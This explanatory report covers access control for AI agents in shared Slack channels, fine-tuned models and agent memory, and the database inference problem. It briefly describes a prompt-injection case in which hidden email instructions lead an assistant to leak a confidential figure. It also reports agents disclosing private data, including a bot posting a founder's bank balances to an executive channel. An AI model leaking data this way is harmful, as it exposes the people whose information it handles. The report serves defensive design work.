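According to Anthropic's launch documentation, anyone in a connected Slack workspace can give Claude tasks in channels by default. A company can restrict this to members of its Claude organisation or to people with a suitable role. Everyone in the channel can still read Claude's answers, including people who aren't allowed to give it tasks.

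An administrator can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as all those that begin with "inc-" for incidents. Anyone who can rename a channel can then change access by moving the channel into or out of the pattern.

The design is, however, easier to review than Channel Agent's. An administrator can compare one bundle with one list of members and limit the bundle to what the least-privileged member may read. If the administrator does this correctly, no member learns anything from Claude that they couldn't have read themselves. Channel Agent's results depend on who asks, so an administrator has no single setting to review.

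### Tenable's analysis and the planned check on users

A week after the launch, the security company Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic. In July it published its analysis, *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026). Tenable found that nothing links the person who tags Claude to that person's permissions in the connected service. Slack's own GitHub integration does make this link, because it uses each user's personal GitHub token.

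Tenable also saw it as a benefit that people can't bring their own privileges into the channel, because Claude can then write only where an administrator has allowed it to.

Anthropic replied to the report in a little over two hours with a detailed explanation of the access model. Two days later, it confirmed that it had passed Tenable's comments about the set-up process to its product team. Tenable's timeline doesn't list a fix, which makes sense because Anthropic had chosen and documented the design. Tenable has a partnership with Anthropic and sells security products, but its description agrees with Anthropic's.

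Its main advice is to treat Slack settings as access control. Companies should review bundles and channel membership together, require approval for invitations to sensitive channels, and use individual permissions where the job allows it.

Anthropic had already announced two additions in June. One would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. The other, an "identity-aware overlay", would apply both limits:

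access for a request = what the channel's accounts may reach ∩ what the asker may reach

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described the overlay as announced but not shipped and advised companies to set up access as if it didn't exist. The overlay still appears not to have shipped. In early December, Anthropic's documentation said that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked".

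The overlay would stop Bob from asking Claude about document B. It wouldn't stop him from reading the answer when Alice asks because, like Channel Agent, it checks only one person. A company would still have to match the bundle to the channel's members.

### Personal access in a shared channel

Anthropic has since allowed some individual access in channels. *Claude Tag*, a page of notes on the product, dates the change to 24 September 2026. If Alice asks for something that needs her calendar or document store, Claude can ask for permission to use her "personal connectors", the tools linked to her Claude account. Other people and scheduled tasks can't use them.

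In one example, an employee asks Claude to compare a plan in her Google Drive with the work her team has finished. Claude reads the finished code with the channel's account and the plan with hers, then posts the comparison to the channel. For her request, Claude's reach is a union:

access for a request = what the channel's accounts may reach ∪ what the asker's connectors may reach

With the union of Alice's permissions and those of the channel's account, Claude can read a document for Alice that only the channel's account may open, and it can tell the channel about a document that only Alice may open. The planned overlay would use the intersection instead, limiting Claude to documents that both Alice and the channel's account may open.

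In the second case, Alice can choose to review every result before Claude posts it, or only those that an automatic check flags. The check looks for topics such as pay, legal advice, medical information and unannounced plans. Anthropic calls it "a screen, not a guarantee", and says the check doesn't test whether other people in the channel have the same access as Alice.

The check therefore depends on the content, regardless of who will read it. It may hold back a salary figure that everyone present is allowed to see, and let through a routine project note that only Alice is allowed to open. It is safer for Alice to review every result, though she may not know the other members' permissions either.

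Colleagues can't open Alice's files through Claude, but they can read whatever it posts from them. This weakens Anthropic's June argument that a shared channel could never become a "side door" into someone's private documents because no personal credentials were involved. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require review of every result drawn from private files. No setting turns the feature off for a whole organisation, so a company that wants to keep a service out of channels has to restrict the connector itself.

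### Fetching only what every member may read

A third design would check the permissions of everyone who can read the answer before the agent reads anything. *Position*, by Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), proposes this for assistants that search company data, and a similar rule for models trained on it. If Alice asks for help with a reply to Bob, the assistant should use only content that both of them may read. If Bob's email was copied to Charlie, the assistant has to check Charlie's permissions too. In a shared document, it has to check the permissions of everyone who can read the document.

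For a channel with a set of members M, let D(m) be the documents that member m may read. The agent may then use:

usable documents = ⋂ D(m), for every m in M

This is the reader-set rule applied earlier. A document is in the intersection exactly when every channel member is in its reader set.

Bhatt and colleagues prefer an early check because later ones can miss a disguised leak. They show how hidden instructions in Bob's email could lead Alice's assistant to look up a confidential figure and work it into a harmless-looking reply. Alice could read the draft, see nothing wrong and send it. A filter that scans the text might also miss the figure. An early check would prevent the leak by stopping the assistant from fetching the figure.

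If some recipients lack access, the researchers allow an exception when Alice explicitly consents. An assistant that sends messages without her review has to leave the content out. A request for consent should name the source, such as "Use the revenue report in a reply to Bob?", because asking her to approve the finished draft would fail in the case the researchers describe.

Okta, which sells software for managing identities and access, makes a similar proposal in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026). Kolhe describes a finance chief's agent in a Slack channel. When a junior analyst asks about the pay budget, the agent answers using the finance chief's access and reveals the chief executive's salary to the whole channel.

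In Okta's design, an authorisation engine works out which data everyone in the channel is allowed to read. A second component gives the agent a token limited to that data, and a third helps the company keep its permission records accurate. The agent can't read the salary file because the token doesn't cover it. "Audience" here means the people who read the answer, not the service named in an OAuth token.

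Kolhe cites four security flaws from 2025 as evidence for this approach, but they only partly support it. Three let data leak to a destination the attacker controlled, so a check on the channel's members would have missed them unless it also covered every outgoing link. The fourth, the ServiceNow flaw, let an attacker impersonate a user, which is a problem with identifying the asker. The finance example is better evidence, although it is hypothetical. Okta says its engine can answer such permission queries in milliseconds, but gives no figures on how useful the agent's answers remain.

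Usefulness is the main difficulty. Suppose a channel's folder contains 100 encrypted documents:

- 40 are open to all employees, and 5 of these are also open to contractors.
- 30 are open to the product team.
- 20 are open to the finance team.
- 10 are open to the legal team.

Alice belongs to all three teams. Her colleagues join the channel one at a time:

| New member | Documents this person may read | Documents everyone may read |
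|---|---|---|
| Alice (all three teams) | 100 | 100 |
| Carol (product and finance) | 90 | 90 |
| Dan (product) | 70 | 70 |
| Erin (finance) | 60 | 40 |
| Grace (contractor) | 5 | 5 |

When Erin joins, the total falls to 40. Every member can read at least 60 documents, but Dan can't read the finance ones and Erin can't read the product ones. When Grace joins, the total falls to five, even if she never looks at the channel.

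Permissions mostly follow teams, so they overlap more than they would if they were random. A channel for one team might lose very little, while a channel that brings several departments together could lose most of its data. Random permissions would make the loss much worse. If each person could read an independent 90% of the documents, ten people would share about 35% (0.9¹⁰) and fifty people about 0.5%.

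The three designs give different results just before Grace joins. Assume that anyone who may read a document may also copy from it, and that Claude Tag's account can read the employee and product documents:

| Design | Documents the agent can use | Of these, closed to at least one member |
|---|---|---|
| Channel Agent, Alice asks | 100 | 60 |
| Channel Agent, Erin asks | 60 | 20 |
| Claude Tag, anyone asks | 70 | 30 |
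| Check on every member | 40 | 0 |

An agent could avoid some of the loss by posting an answer based on the 40 shared documents and sending Alice a fuller one privately. It should also tell her that the public answer is incomplete, since a confident summary of 40 documents could mislead people who assume it covers all 100.

If anyone in the company can join a public channel and read its history, the check should cover everyone who could join, not only current members. This would leave only the 40 documents open to all employees, or only five if contractors can join as well.

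### When someone joins later

Suppose only Alice and Carol are in a channel on Monday, and the agent posts a summary of documents A and B. Both women are allowed to read both documents, so even the strictest of the three designs allows the summary. On Thursday, Alice adds Bob, who isn't allowed to read B. Tenable notes that a new member of a Slack channel can see its earlier messages, so Bob can read the summary.

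A check at retrieval can't prevent this, because Bob wasn't in the audience on Monday. The rule has to hold each time someone reads the message. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that people gain and lose access, but leave the problem for future work.

A company could simply hide all earlier messages from late joiners, but that would remove the context a new colleague most needs. A more precise method is to store each answer with a list of its sources and hide only the answers whose sources the newcomer can't open. This method would also have to cover people's replies, because hiding a summary wouldn't help much if Carol had written "So B means we lose the contract" under it.

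The easiest measure is to warn whoever adds the new member. Before Alice adds Bob, the software could tell her that one earlier answer used a document he can't open. She could then ask the document's owner for permission or start a new channel. The software would still need to have kept a list of the sources for each answer.

The agent's memory raises the same problem. Anthropic says Claude remembers facts from each channel and can read notes saved from public channels across the workspace. Even if the old messages were hidden, Bob might learn the same facts by asking Claude, unless each note recorded who may read it.

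### A bank balance in a company channel

In October 2026, the technology founder and investor Shane Mac said that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances to his company's Slack under his name. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) describes screenshots of Mac's exchange with the agent, a Grok Bot made by SpaceXAI. The bot had posted a "monthly financial audit", including details of his spending on a home gym, to a channel for the company's executives. When Mac confronted it, the bot apologised and said it would delete the message if it was still there.

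Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that the leak happened after agents shared one cloud computer. The public account comes largely from Mac, so the exact sequence is uncertain, but the permissions are fairly clear. Mac had connected the bot to his bank account, and it could post to Slack as him, so it had valid access to both but sent the data to the wrong place.

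Claude Tag's rules for personal connectors would probably have helped. A scheduled audit couldn't have used those connectors in a channel. If Mac had requested the audit there, he could have chosen to review the result before it was posted. The automatic check alone would have been less certain to catch the problem, because Anthropic's listed examples of sensitive content don't include personal bank balances.

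Checking every reader's access at retrieval might not have prevented the leak either. An audit of Mac's own finances is presumably for Mac, so the bot could have retrieved the balances for Mac alone and then posted them in the wrong channel. Before posting, the bot also needed to check that every member of the executive channel was allowed to see the balances. That check would have required the access restriction to stay attached to the balances after they left the bank.

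## Microsoft Copilot Tuning: access lists for models trained on restricted documents

A company can train a model on its documents instead of having an agent look them up. Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of texts, so that it picks up their facts, vocabulary and style. Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning does this with files from a company's SharePoint sites, for example to build an agent that drafts contracts in the legal department's style.

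The resulting model is derived content, like a summary, but it is much harder to check. The owner of document B can read a one-page summary before releasing it, but nobody can read through a model that way, and people can keep asking it new questions for as long as it exists.

Microsoft has offered Copilot Tuning only to selected customers with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. According to *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, model tuning stopped on 20 August 2026 while Microsoft moved it to Copilot Studio. Microsoft planned to begin general release in December. Agents that already used tuned models kept them.

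### Who may use the model

Bhatt and colleagues, who also want assistants to check every recipient's access before retrieving anything, propose a simple principle for fine-tuning. A person may use a model only if that person may read every private document in its training data. If R(d) is the set of people who may read document d, and D is the set of training documents, then:

people who may use the model = ⋂ R(d), for every d in D

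This applies the reader-set rule for summaries to a model. In the researchers' example, a company trains a model on HR data that includes its pay policies, then lets Bob, who doesn't work in HR, use it. Bob might learn the policies by asking an ordinary question, without trying to extract them. The model can also leak a policy by paraphrasing it, without repeating any sentence from the original.

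A company can choose both the documents used to train a model and the people who will use it, whereas the sources of a summary depend largely on the request.

### Choosing the documents and the people together

Suppose a company has four documents:

- Alice, Bob and Carol may read document A.
- Alice, Carol and Dan may read document B.
- Only Alice may read document C.
- Only Dan may read document D.

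Imagine the documents on one side of a page and the people on the other, with a line from each document to everyone who may read it. A safe choice is a set of documents and a set of people in which every document has a line to every person. Mathematicians call this a biclique. The example has five that can't be made larger:

| People who may use the model | Training documents | People × documents |
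|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carol | A | 3 |
| Alice, Carol, Dan | B | 3 |
| Alice, Carol | A, B | 4 |
| Alice | A, B, C | 3 |
| Dan | B, D | 2 |

A model for three people can be trained on only one document, a model for Alice and Carol on two, and a model for Alice alone on three. No model can serve all four people, because no document is open to all of them.

The last column counts the lines in each biclique. Bhatt and colleagues look for the highest count, which here belongs to the model for Alice and Carol. The count is a rough guide to usefulness because it treats all documents and people alike. If the company wants a contract-drafting agent and all its good contracts are in document C, the model for Alice alone would be better. The researchers suggest giving important documents or people more weight, but leave this for future work.

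Weights would also help with groups. The method can treat a whole security group as one entity, so without weights, a group of 500 people counts the same as one person.

### Why the best choice is hard to find

If an administrator names the people who will use the model, choosing its training documents is easy. The software goes through the access control lists (ACLs) once and keeps every document that all those people may read.

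The problem is much harder if the software also has to choose the people. The number of possible groups that *n* people can form is 2ⁿ − 1, which is 15 for four people but more than a trillion for forty. Finding the biclique with the most lines is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut, which they say is part of Copilot Tuning:

1. Take each different ACL as a candidate group of people.
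2. Find every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard the candidate if it has too few people or documents.
5. Choose the remaining candidate with the highest value of people × documents.

In the example, the shortcut misses the best answer, which is the model for Alice and Carol. It tries only the ACLs of A, B, C and D, and none of them consists of exactly those two people. The best candidates it finds have a count of 3 instead of 4.

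The researchers argue that this matters little in practice, because a few ACLs usually cover most of a company's documents. If one of those ACLs matches the group in the best biclique, the shortcut is certain to find that biclique. Their claim about ACLs is plausible where files inherit permissions from a shared site, but less so where employees share files one by one. A miss can't cause a leak, but it leaves the company with a model that covers fewer documents or serves fewer people than it could have.

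Microsoft says that Copilot Tuning leaves out of the training data any file that the security groups chosen for the model can't open. It also suggests other groups that would let the model train on more material.

### Would filters or differential privacy be enough?

Bhatt and colleagues reject the alternative of training one model on all of a company's documents and trying to stop it from revealing restricted information, because no available method guarantees that it won't.

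One method is to scan the model's answers, as data loss prevention (DLP) software does. A scanner can recognise a bank account number, but it can't determine whether an answer to Bob came from a document he isn't allowed to read. Suppose a restricted file lists a 12% bonus for managers. A scanner might catch "12%" but miss "about an eighth of their salary". If it blocked every mention of bonuses, it would also block information from the staff handbook that Bob is allowed to read.

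Another method is differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the model. Under the basic definition, if two training sets differ in one record, the probability of any training outcome can differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For *k* related records, the limit weakens to e^(kε).

With ε = 0.5, the limit for one record is a factor of about 1.6. If a pay policy appears in 20 emails and reports, the limit for all 20 together is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. The company could use a much smaller ε, but the model would learn much less.

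This argument is convincing for policies and plans that many documents discuss. It is weaker for an isolated fact, such as one customer's complaint among 100,000, the kind of fact differential privacy was designed to protect. A further problem in both cases is that everyone gets the same model, so hiding a pay policy from Bob also hides it from the HR staff who need it.

The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee depends on correct ACLs. If someone has saved a sensitive file on a SharePoint site that all staff can open, a model trained on it could reveal its contents to anyone in the company. A scanner might catch a bank account number even when the ACL is wrong, so it makes sense to use both, with the ACLs controlling who may use the model and the scanner as a backup.

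### Models that answer according to role

Some researchers have tried to make a single model answer differently depending on the user's role. This would avoid having to choose between training on more documents and letting more people use the model, but so far these models make too many mistakes to replace access control.

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for two invented organisations with 20 roles each. The models that wrote answers failed to refuse between 24% and 50% of unauthorised requests. The most accurate system was a small separate model that only decided whether to allow a request, and it was right 90% of the time. It rejected almost all requests from roles outside the organisation, but let through 19% of requests from real roles that lacked access, which is the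 more common situation in a company. The researchers didn't test a way to add or change roles without retraining.

More recent results are better. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, adjust a model's internal activity while it writes, with a different adjustment for each permission level. They tested this on medical, financial, logistics and HR records, with four permission levels for each kind of user. The table shows how often two models revealed something the user wasn't allowed to know:

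| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules written in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 2.5% |

PERMIT did this without making the permitted answers much worse. It also worked fairly well when users claimed more authority than they had. In that test, Llama leaked in 1% of cases with PERMIT and in 14% with rules in the prompt.

However, even a low leakage rate can make a leak likely when someone can ask many questions. If each question has an independent 2.5% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 100 questions is 92%. In the tests, the restricted records were in the prompt, so the results don't show whether PERMIT would protect facts a model learned in training. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend their method as an addition to access control, not a replacement.

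A separate check can help if the output is easy to inspect. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) had models write database queries, then used a second step to compare each query with the access policy. This reduced the number of requests that the system wrongly allowed. Software can compare a query with a list because the query names the tables and columns it will read, whereas an ordinary written answer doesn't name its sources this way.

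### Separate adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. A company can train several adapters for one model and switch between them, which is cheaper than training several whole models.

*AdapterSwap*, which Almheiri and colleagues describe, uses a separate adapter for each level of access and combines the ones a user is entitled to. With one adapter for each document in the example, Alice could use A, B and C, while Dan could use B and D. Each user would benefit from every document they may read, and the company wouldn't have to choose between training on more documents and letting more people use the model.

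More adapters require more computing and maintenance, which *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as substantial when there are many roles. Each adapter also needs the right training documents. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), users unlock an adapter with a key, and models leaked much less personal information when the key was wrong or missing. But the key controls only which adapter is used, not what that adapter has learned. If a company trains the sales team's adapter on an HR file, a valid sales key still gives access to what the adapter learned from that file. The principle of Bhatt and colleagues therefore applies to each adapter separately.

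### Vectors of clinical summaries

Many systems also store vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text, and use them to search documents or monitor what an agent is doing. A vector looks meaningless to a person, so a company might let analysts see the vectors but not the documents they were computed from.

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is safe. They had a model summarise hospital stays and saved two vectors from each prompt before the model began to write. One came from the last word or word fragment of the prompt, and the other was an average over the whole prompt. They then trained simple classifiers to use the vectors to guess which of five recorded race groups the patient belonged to. Each group was equally common in the test, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

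The classifiers were right about 23% of the time with the last-position vector and about 32% with the average. The prompts didn't include the race field from the patient's record, so the signal must have come from the clinical notes.

The researchers trained the summarising model to remove this information from the last-position vector. Accuracy on that vector fell to 20.3%, almost the same as guessing, but accuracy on the average stayed at about 32%. When they continued the same training, accuracy on the last-position vector rose again to almost 23%. Training aimed at the average itself only reduced accuracy on the average to about 31%.

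An accuracy of 32% is too low to identify one patient's race reliably, but it is still a leak, and stronger classifiers might extract more. The summaries revealed the patient's race about 30% of the time, as did summaries written by people, so hiding the vectors wouldn't fully solve the problem. The safest rule is to limit access to a vector to the people who can read its source, unless tests on that exact kind of vector justify looser access. Even then, a test for race doesn't show whether someone could recover a diagnosis.

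### An agent's memory

An agent that remembers conversations can learn something from one group of people and repeat it to another. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026), an independent researcher, proposes storing each fact with its audience, meaning the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use the fact later only if:

current viewers ⊆ original audience

Suppose Alice's agent records a fact in a chat between Alice and Bob. It can use the fact whenever only those two are present, even in a different app, but not once Carol joins them. If Carol was present when the agent recorded the fact, the agent can later use it with all three, or with Alice and Bob alone. When the agent can't tell who is present, it uses only public facts.

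The check happens before the model sees the fact, so the model can't reveal it by mistake. The check also limits the harm from false information that someone plants in the agent's memory, because the planted text can't expand the set of users allowed to see it.

No forbidden fact reached the model in 79 invented scenarios, and the agent fell back to public facts in all 16 cases where it was supposed to. Liu points out that the rule guarantees this result if the software applies it correctly. The test is therefore evidence that the software works, but not that the rule would withstand determined attackers. The design also assumes that the chat system correctly reports who is present.

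One of the agent's memory stores kept a summary of each person or thing the agent had information about. These summaries were harder to handle because they could mix facts from several conversations without recording where each fact came from. The agent couldn't check the facts separately, so it withheld the summaries from everyone except its owner.

The audience can differ from the set of people allowed to read a source. If Alice quotes document B to Bob by mistake, the audience is Alice and Bob, even though Bob isn't on B's ACL. The agent can then repeat the quotation to Bob, but would withhold it from Dan, who is allowed to read B and wasn't in the chat.

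### When someone loses access to a source

Suppose Alice and Carol use a model trained on documents A and B, and B's owner then removes Carol from that document's access list. Microsoft says such changes don't automatically apply to a tuned model, so an administrator has to update the model's permissions. Until then, Carol can still query the model.

This is worse than leaving an old summary in her mailbox. The summary contains only what she has already received, but the model might tell her things from B that she never read. She should therefore lose access to the model as soon as she loses access to any of its training documents. The company can do this by keeping a list of those documents and checking their current ACLs whenever someone uses the model:

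people who may use the model now = ⋂ R_now(d), for every d in D

Alice can keep using the same model, so the company doesn't need to retrain it for her. Carol also loses what the model learned from A, even though she is still allowed to read A, unless the company trains another model without B. If each document had its own adapter, the company could turn off the one for B.

Copilot Tuning appears to be less strict. Microsoft says that tuned agents respect the access control lists of their training data. But according to its admin guide, the system copies the chosen files and their permissions at the time of tuning. The agent's owner can change who may use it at any time, and the guide doesn't mention checking whether new users may read the training files. Microsoft sensibly advises treating each model as "a copy of the trained data", but this leaves administrators to keep the copy's permissions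 up to date.

Changing permissions doesn't erase information from a model. If someone makes a valid request under privacy law to delete their data, Microsoft says the company must retrain the model. Deleting a tuned agent also deletes its model and the copied files. But the original files' retention rules don't apply to the copies, which Microsoft may keep for up to two years while the agent is active, so a company that has to delete a file after 90 days needs to track which agents were trained on it. Turning off Copilot Tuning doesn't help, because existing agents continue to work.

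Vectors are easier to manage if each one comes from a single document. The system can store the document's identifier with the vector, check the current ACL before each search, and delete the vector when someone deletes the document.

An agent's memory needs both kinds of record. Liu's design fixes the audience when the agent records a fact, and Liu makes no claims about deletion. If Carol was present when Alice discussed document B, the agent could still repeat the details to her after she lost access. For facts that come from documents, the agent could also store the source and check:

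current viewers ⊆ original audience ∩ R_now(source)

This would stop the agent from repeating B to Carol or Alice's mistaken quotation to Bob. It would sometimes be too strict, for example if Alice had permission to tell Bob about one paragraph. The agent would then also need a record of that permission.

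## Combining data from several systems

An agent can obey the access rules on every source it opens and still disclose a secret by combining their contents, because facts that are harmless separately may be sensitive together. A restriction can also be lost when data moves to a system that cannot record or enforce it.

### Two payroll totals and one salary

Suppose Bob may see his team's monthly payroll total but not anyone's salary. In March, the total for five people is £21,400. Henry leaves at the end of the month, nobody else's pay changes, and the April total for the remaining four is £16,900. Bob asks his agent why the payroll fell. The agent reads both totals and the staff calendar, then explains that Henry's departure accounts for the difference:

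£21,400 − £16,900 = £4,500

Bob now knows Henry's monthly salary. Alice, Bob and Carol may read all three sources, while only Alice may read Henry's salary. The reader-set rule gives:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Alice, Bob, Carol} = {Alice, Bob, Carol}

The rule therefore lets the agent give Bob this answer. An intersection can only combine restrictions the sources already have, and neither the totals nor the calendar has the restriction on Henry's salary. That restriction is in the HR system, which the agent never opened.

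A minimum group size wouldn't necessarily help. If finance refuses totals for fewer than four people, both totals still pass. If a replacement started the day after Henry left, the difference between the totals would show only the gap between the two salaries. But an agent that also found the replacement's salary in a job advertisement could work out Henry's.

To be safe, the agent would also have to check who may read each fact that follows from its sources:

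safe readers = people who may read every source ∩ people who may read every fact that follows from them

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls this problem "genuinely unsolved in the general case" and gives three reasons why agents make it harder: nobody has formally specified how a neural network combines its inputs, the agent may discover new sources as it works, and the user may not know which sources contributed to the answer.

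### The inference problem in databases

People can ask a series of permitted questions and infer new information from the answers. Database researchers call this the inference problem, and Dobkin, Jones and Lipton discuss it in an early paper, *Secure Databases*. Role-based access control (RBAC) doesn't prevent it because, as Xue Ying Chen explains in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, RBAC protects against direct access but not indirect disclosure.

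Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report 005*, reviewed the research for the US government in the 1990s. They distinguish two ways in which a collection can be more sensitive than its parts:

- In data association, the link between two facts is sensitive. An employee's name and a salary figure may both be harmless until someone connects them.
- In cardinal aggregation, the number of similar records matters. One entry from a staff directory may be harmless while the whole directory is not.

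Good database design can control data association. For example, a company could keep names and salaries in separate tables and restrict the table that links them. This wouldn't protect Henry, because the two totals reveal the link without that table. Effective controls for cardinal aggregation were still a research question when Ashby and colleagues wrote.

Checking every combination in advance is impractical. A set of *n* facts has 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more, which is about a million for 20 facts and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Checking only pairs would be much easier, but it would miss the payroll example, which needs two totals and a calendar entry. A company with 10,000 records has about 167 billion groups of three, and somebody would have to decide whether each one reveals anything sensitive.

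Even a complete check of the database would miss some inferences. Many researchers assumed that people use only information in the database, which is called the "closed-world assumption". Ashby and colleagues point out that people also use common knowledge and expertise, and can learn from a record being missing or changed. The assumption also suits language models badly, because they use a great deal of general knowledge in every task.

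Another approach is to record each person's queries and refuse any that would reveal a secret when combined with earlier answers. Finance could refuse to show Bob the April total because he had already seen the March one, but then he couldn't manage his budget. Finance could instead add random errors of a few thousand pounds to the totals, which would hide the salary but make the totals much less useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that neither method transfers directly to agents. Researchers designed both for statistical queries on a fixed set of data, whereas an agent combines changing results from many kinds of tools.

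*FactGate* (2026) adapts the idea of a running record for agents, with a gateway that counts how much data an agent has seen during a task. In a pilot with ten expense records, the agent had to count a department's receipts and list those for at least 1,000. It first asked for more records than it needed. The gateway refused in all nine runs, and the agent then narrowed its query and finished in a median of five steps. A running limit therefore needn't stop legitimate work, although a test with ten records is far from realistic. A simple count wouldn't protect Henry, however, because his salary can be worked out from only two figures and a date.

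### Classification by compilation

Since nobody can check every combination, an organisation can have officials identify the dangerous ones. The United States does this for classified information. Under ordinary derivative classification, a summary takes its markings from its sources, so a summary of unclassified facts would be unclassified. A separate rule, classification by compilation, covers unclassified facts that reveal something more when combined.

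Under the previous executive order, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a combination of items could be classified only if it revealed an additional association or relationship that met the usual standards for classification and that the individual items didn't reveal. The current directive in the eCFR also requires an additional association or relationship.

Consider two paragraphs about an invented harbour:

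1. (U) All the patrol boats dock at the east pier.
2. (U) The east pier will close for repairs from 3 to 10 March, and its boats will move to another port.

Data combined from several systems can reveal, for example, a week without patrols. If a classification guide lists this combination as Secret, the person who writes the summary marks it Secret. If the combination reveals something new that may need classification, the writer has to refer it to an official with original classification authority.

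Each paragraph of the finished summary keeps its (U) marking, but the document as a whole is marked Secret. The document must also state clearly when the paragraphs form a classified compilation and when they don't, so that a colleague can still quote one separately.

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) also requires the official's guidance on combinations to be specific and clear. The official should check whether someone else has already classified the same combination. The rule can also raise the level of facts that are already classified, for example if two Confidential items together reveal something Secret.

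A collection of unclassified data has to reveal something new to become classified, and its size alone isn't enough. According to FAS, Navy classifiers were once told to consider classification by compilation because their networks held so much data. The Department of Defense now tells officials to avoid classifying a collection merely for its size, unless they can explain how its release would damage national security. An agent may therefore create a secret by connecting two unclassified sentences, even though putting 500 unclassified reports in one folder doesn't necessarily create one.

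Software could compare a summary's sources with the combinations listed in a guide, but the guide covers only those that an official foresaw. A company could do something similar on a small scale, for example by treating any answer that combines payroll totals with staff changes as salary data and letting only people with access to salaries read it. This would protect Henry with few drawbacks, but someone has to think of the combination before an agent combines the data.

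### Experiments with scattered private facts

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, uses the term "composition" only for disclosures that require two or more responses to emerge. It describes composition as the privacy problem most specific to agents and the one that checking individual steps does least to address.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether a group of agents could prevent an attacker from learning private information by combining their answers. Each defending agent had a table with part of the information. One table might link customer numbers to names, another might link them to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. An attacking agent questioned the defenders one at a time. In one example, the combined answers showed that a customer with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring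 himself for one.

The 119 test scenarios included both sensitive and harmless conclusions. Defenders could answer or refuse each question. Refusing everything would protect the secrets but make the agents useless. The attacker received a correct plan in advance, so the results are closer to a worst case than to the success rate of an attacker who has to work out what to ask.

In the simplest of the six defences, each defender reasoned step by step about its own data. The second added a list of sensitive combinations, and the third added a history of past questions. With "theory of mind", a defender also estimated what the questioner already knew and might be trying to learn. In self-voting, one defender made the decision several times and refused if any vote was to refuse. In collaborative consensus, the defenders shared their histories, and any one of them could block an answer.

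Each cell shows the percentage of secrets protected, followed by the percentage of harmless tasks completed:

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| With a list of combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| With the list and a history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
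| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Collaborative consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

A list of dangerous combinations barely helped the two weaker models, even with a history of questions, while GPT-5 used both the list and the history well. Theory of mind protected most secrets but lowered the share of harmless tasks completed, by 13 percentage points for Gemini. Collaborative consensus protected almost as many secrets and allowed slightly more harmless tasks to be completed than step-by-step reasoning alone.

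Patil and colleagues conclude that collaboration gives the best balance. The evidence is strongest for Gemini. Collaboration has the highest average of the two percentages with Gemini and, by about one point, with Qwen, but two other defences average slightly higher with GPT-5. When the researchers paired each sensitive scenario with a harmless one, even the best combination, Gemini with collaborative consensus, got both right in only 61.8% of pairs.

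Collaboration also has a drawback that these percentages don't measure. The shared history contains the defenders' earlier answers, so it puts the information that the company had kept apart in one place. The company would have to restrict access to that history as tightly as access to the secrets themselves.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak that happens without an attacker. In its example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare an expense report for a manager. The assistant finds a restaurant bill, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. It then tells the manager that the employee may be looking for another job.

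The researchers built 1,000 such cases, each with six tools. The agent needed two to five of the tools, and every record it needed contained both useful information and a fragment of the secret. On average, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the secret in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the secret depended on two sources to 93.4% when it depended on five.

Limiting the agent to the tools it needed barely reduced disclosure. Two models tested this way disclosed the secret in 85.5% of cases, compared with 85.9% with all six tools. This is a serious problem for task-based access limits, which can remove unnecessary sources but not the sensitive part of a necessary one.

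Better instructions and training helped more, though not enough:

- Turning on extended reasoning reduced disclosure from 89.4% to 81.4% for four models. Telling them to include only what the task required reduced it further to 69.8%, but they then completed 94.2% of tasks instead of 97.9%.
- Training Qwen3-32B on examples of safe answers reduced disclosure from 78.4% to 64.8% in a separate set of 500 cases. Completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%.

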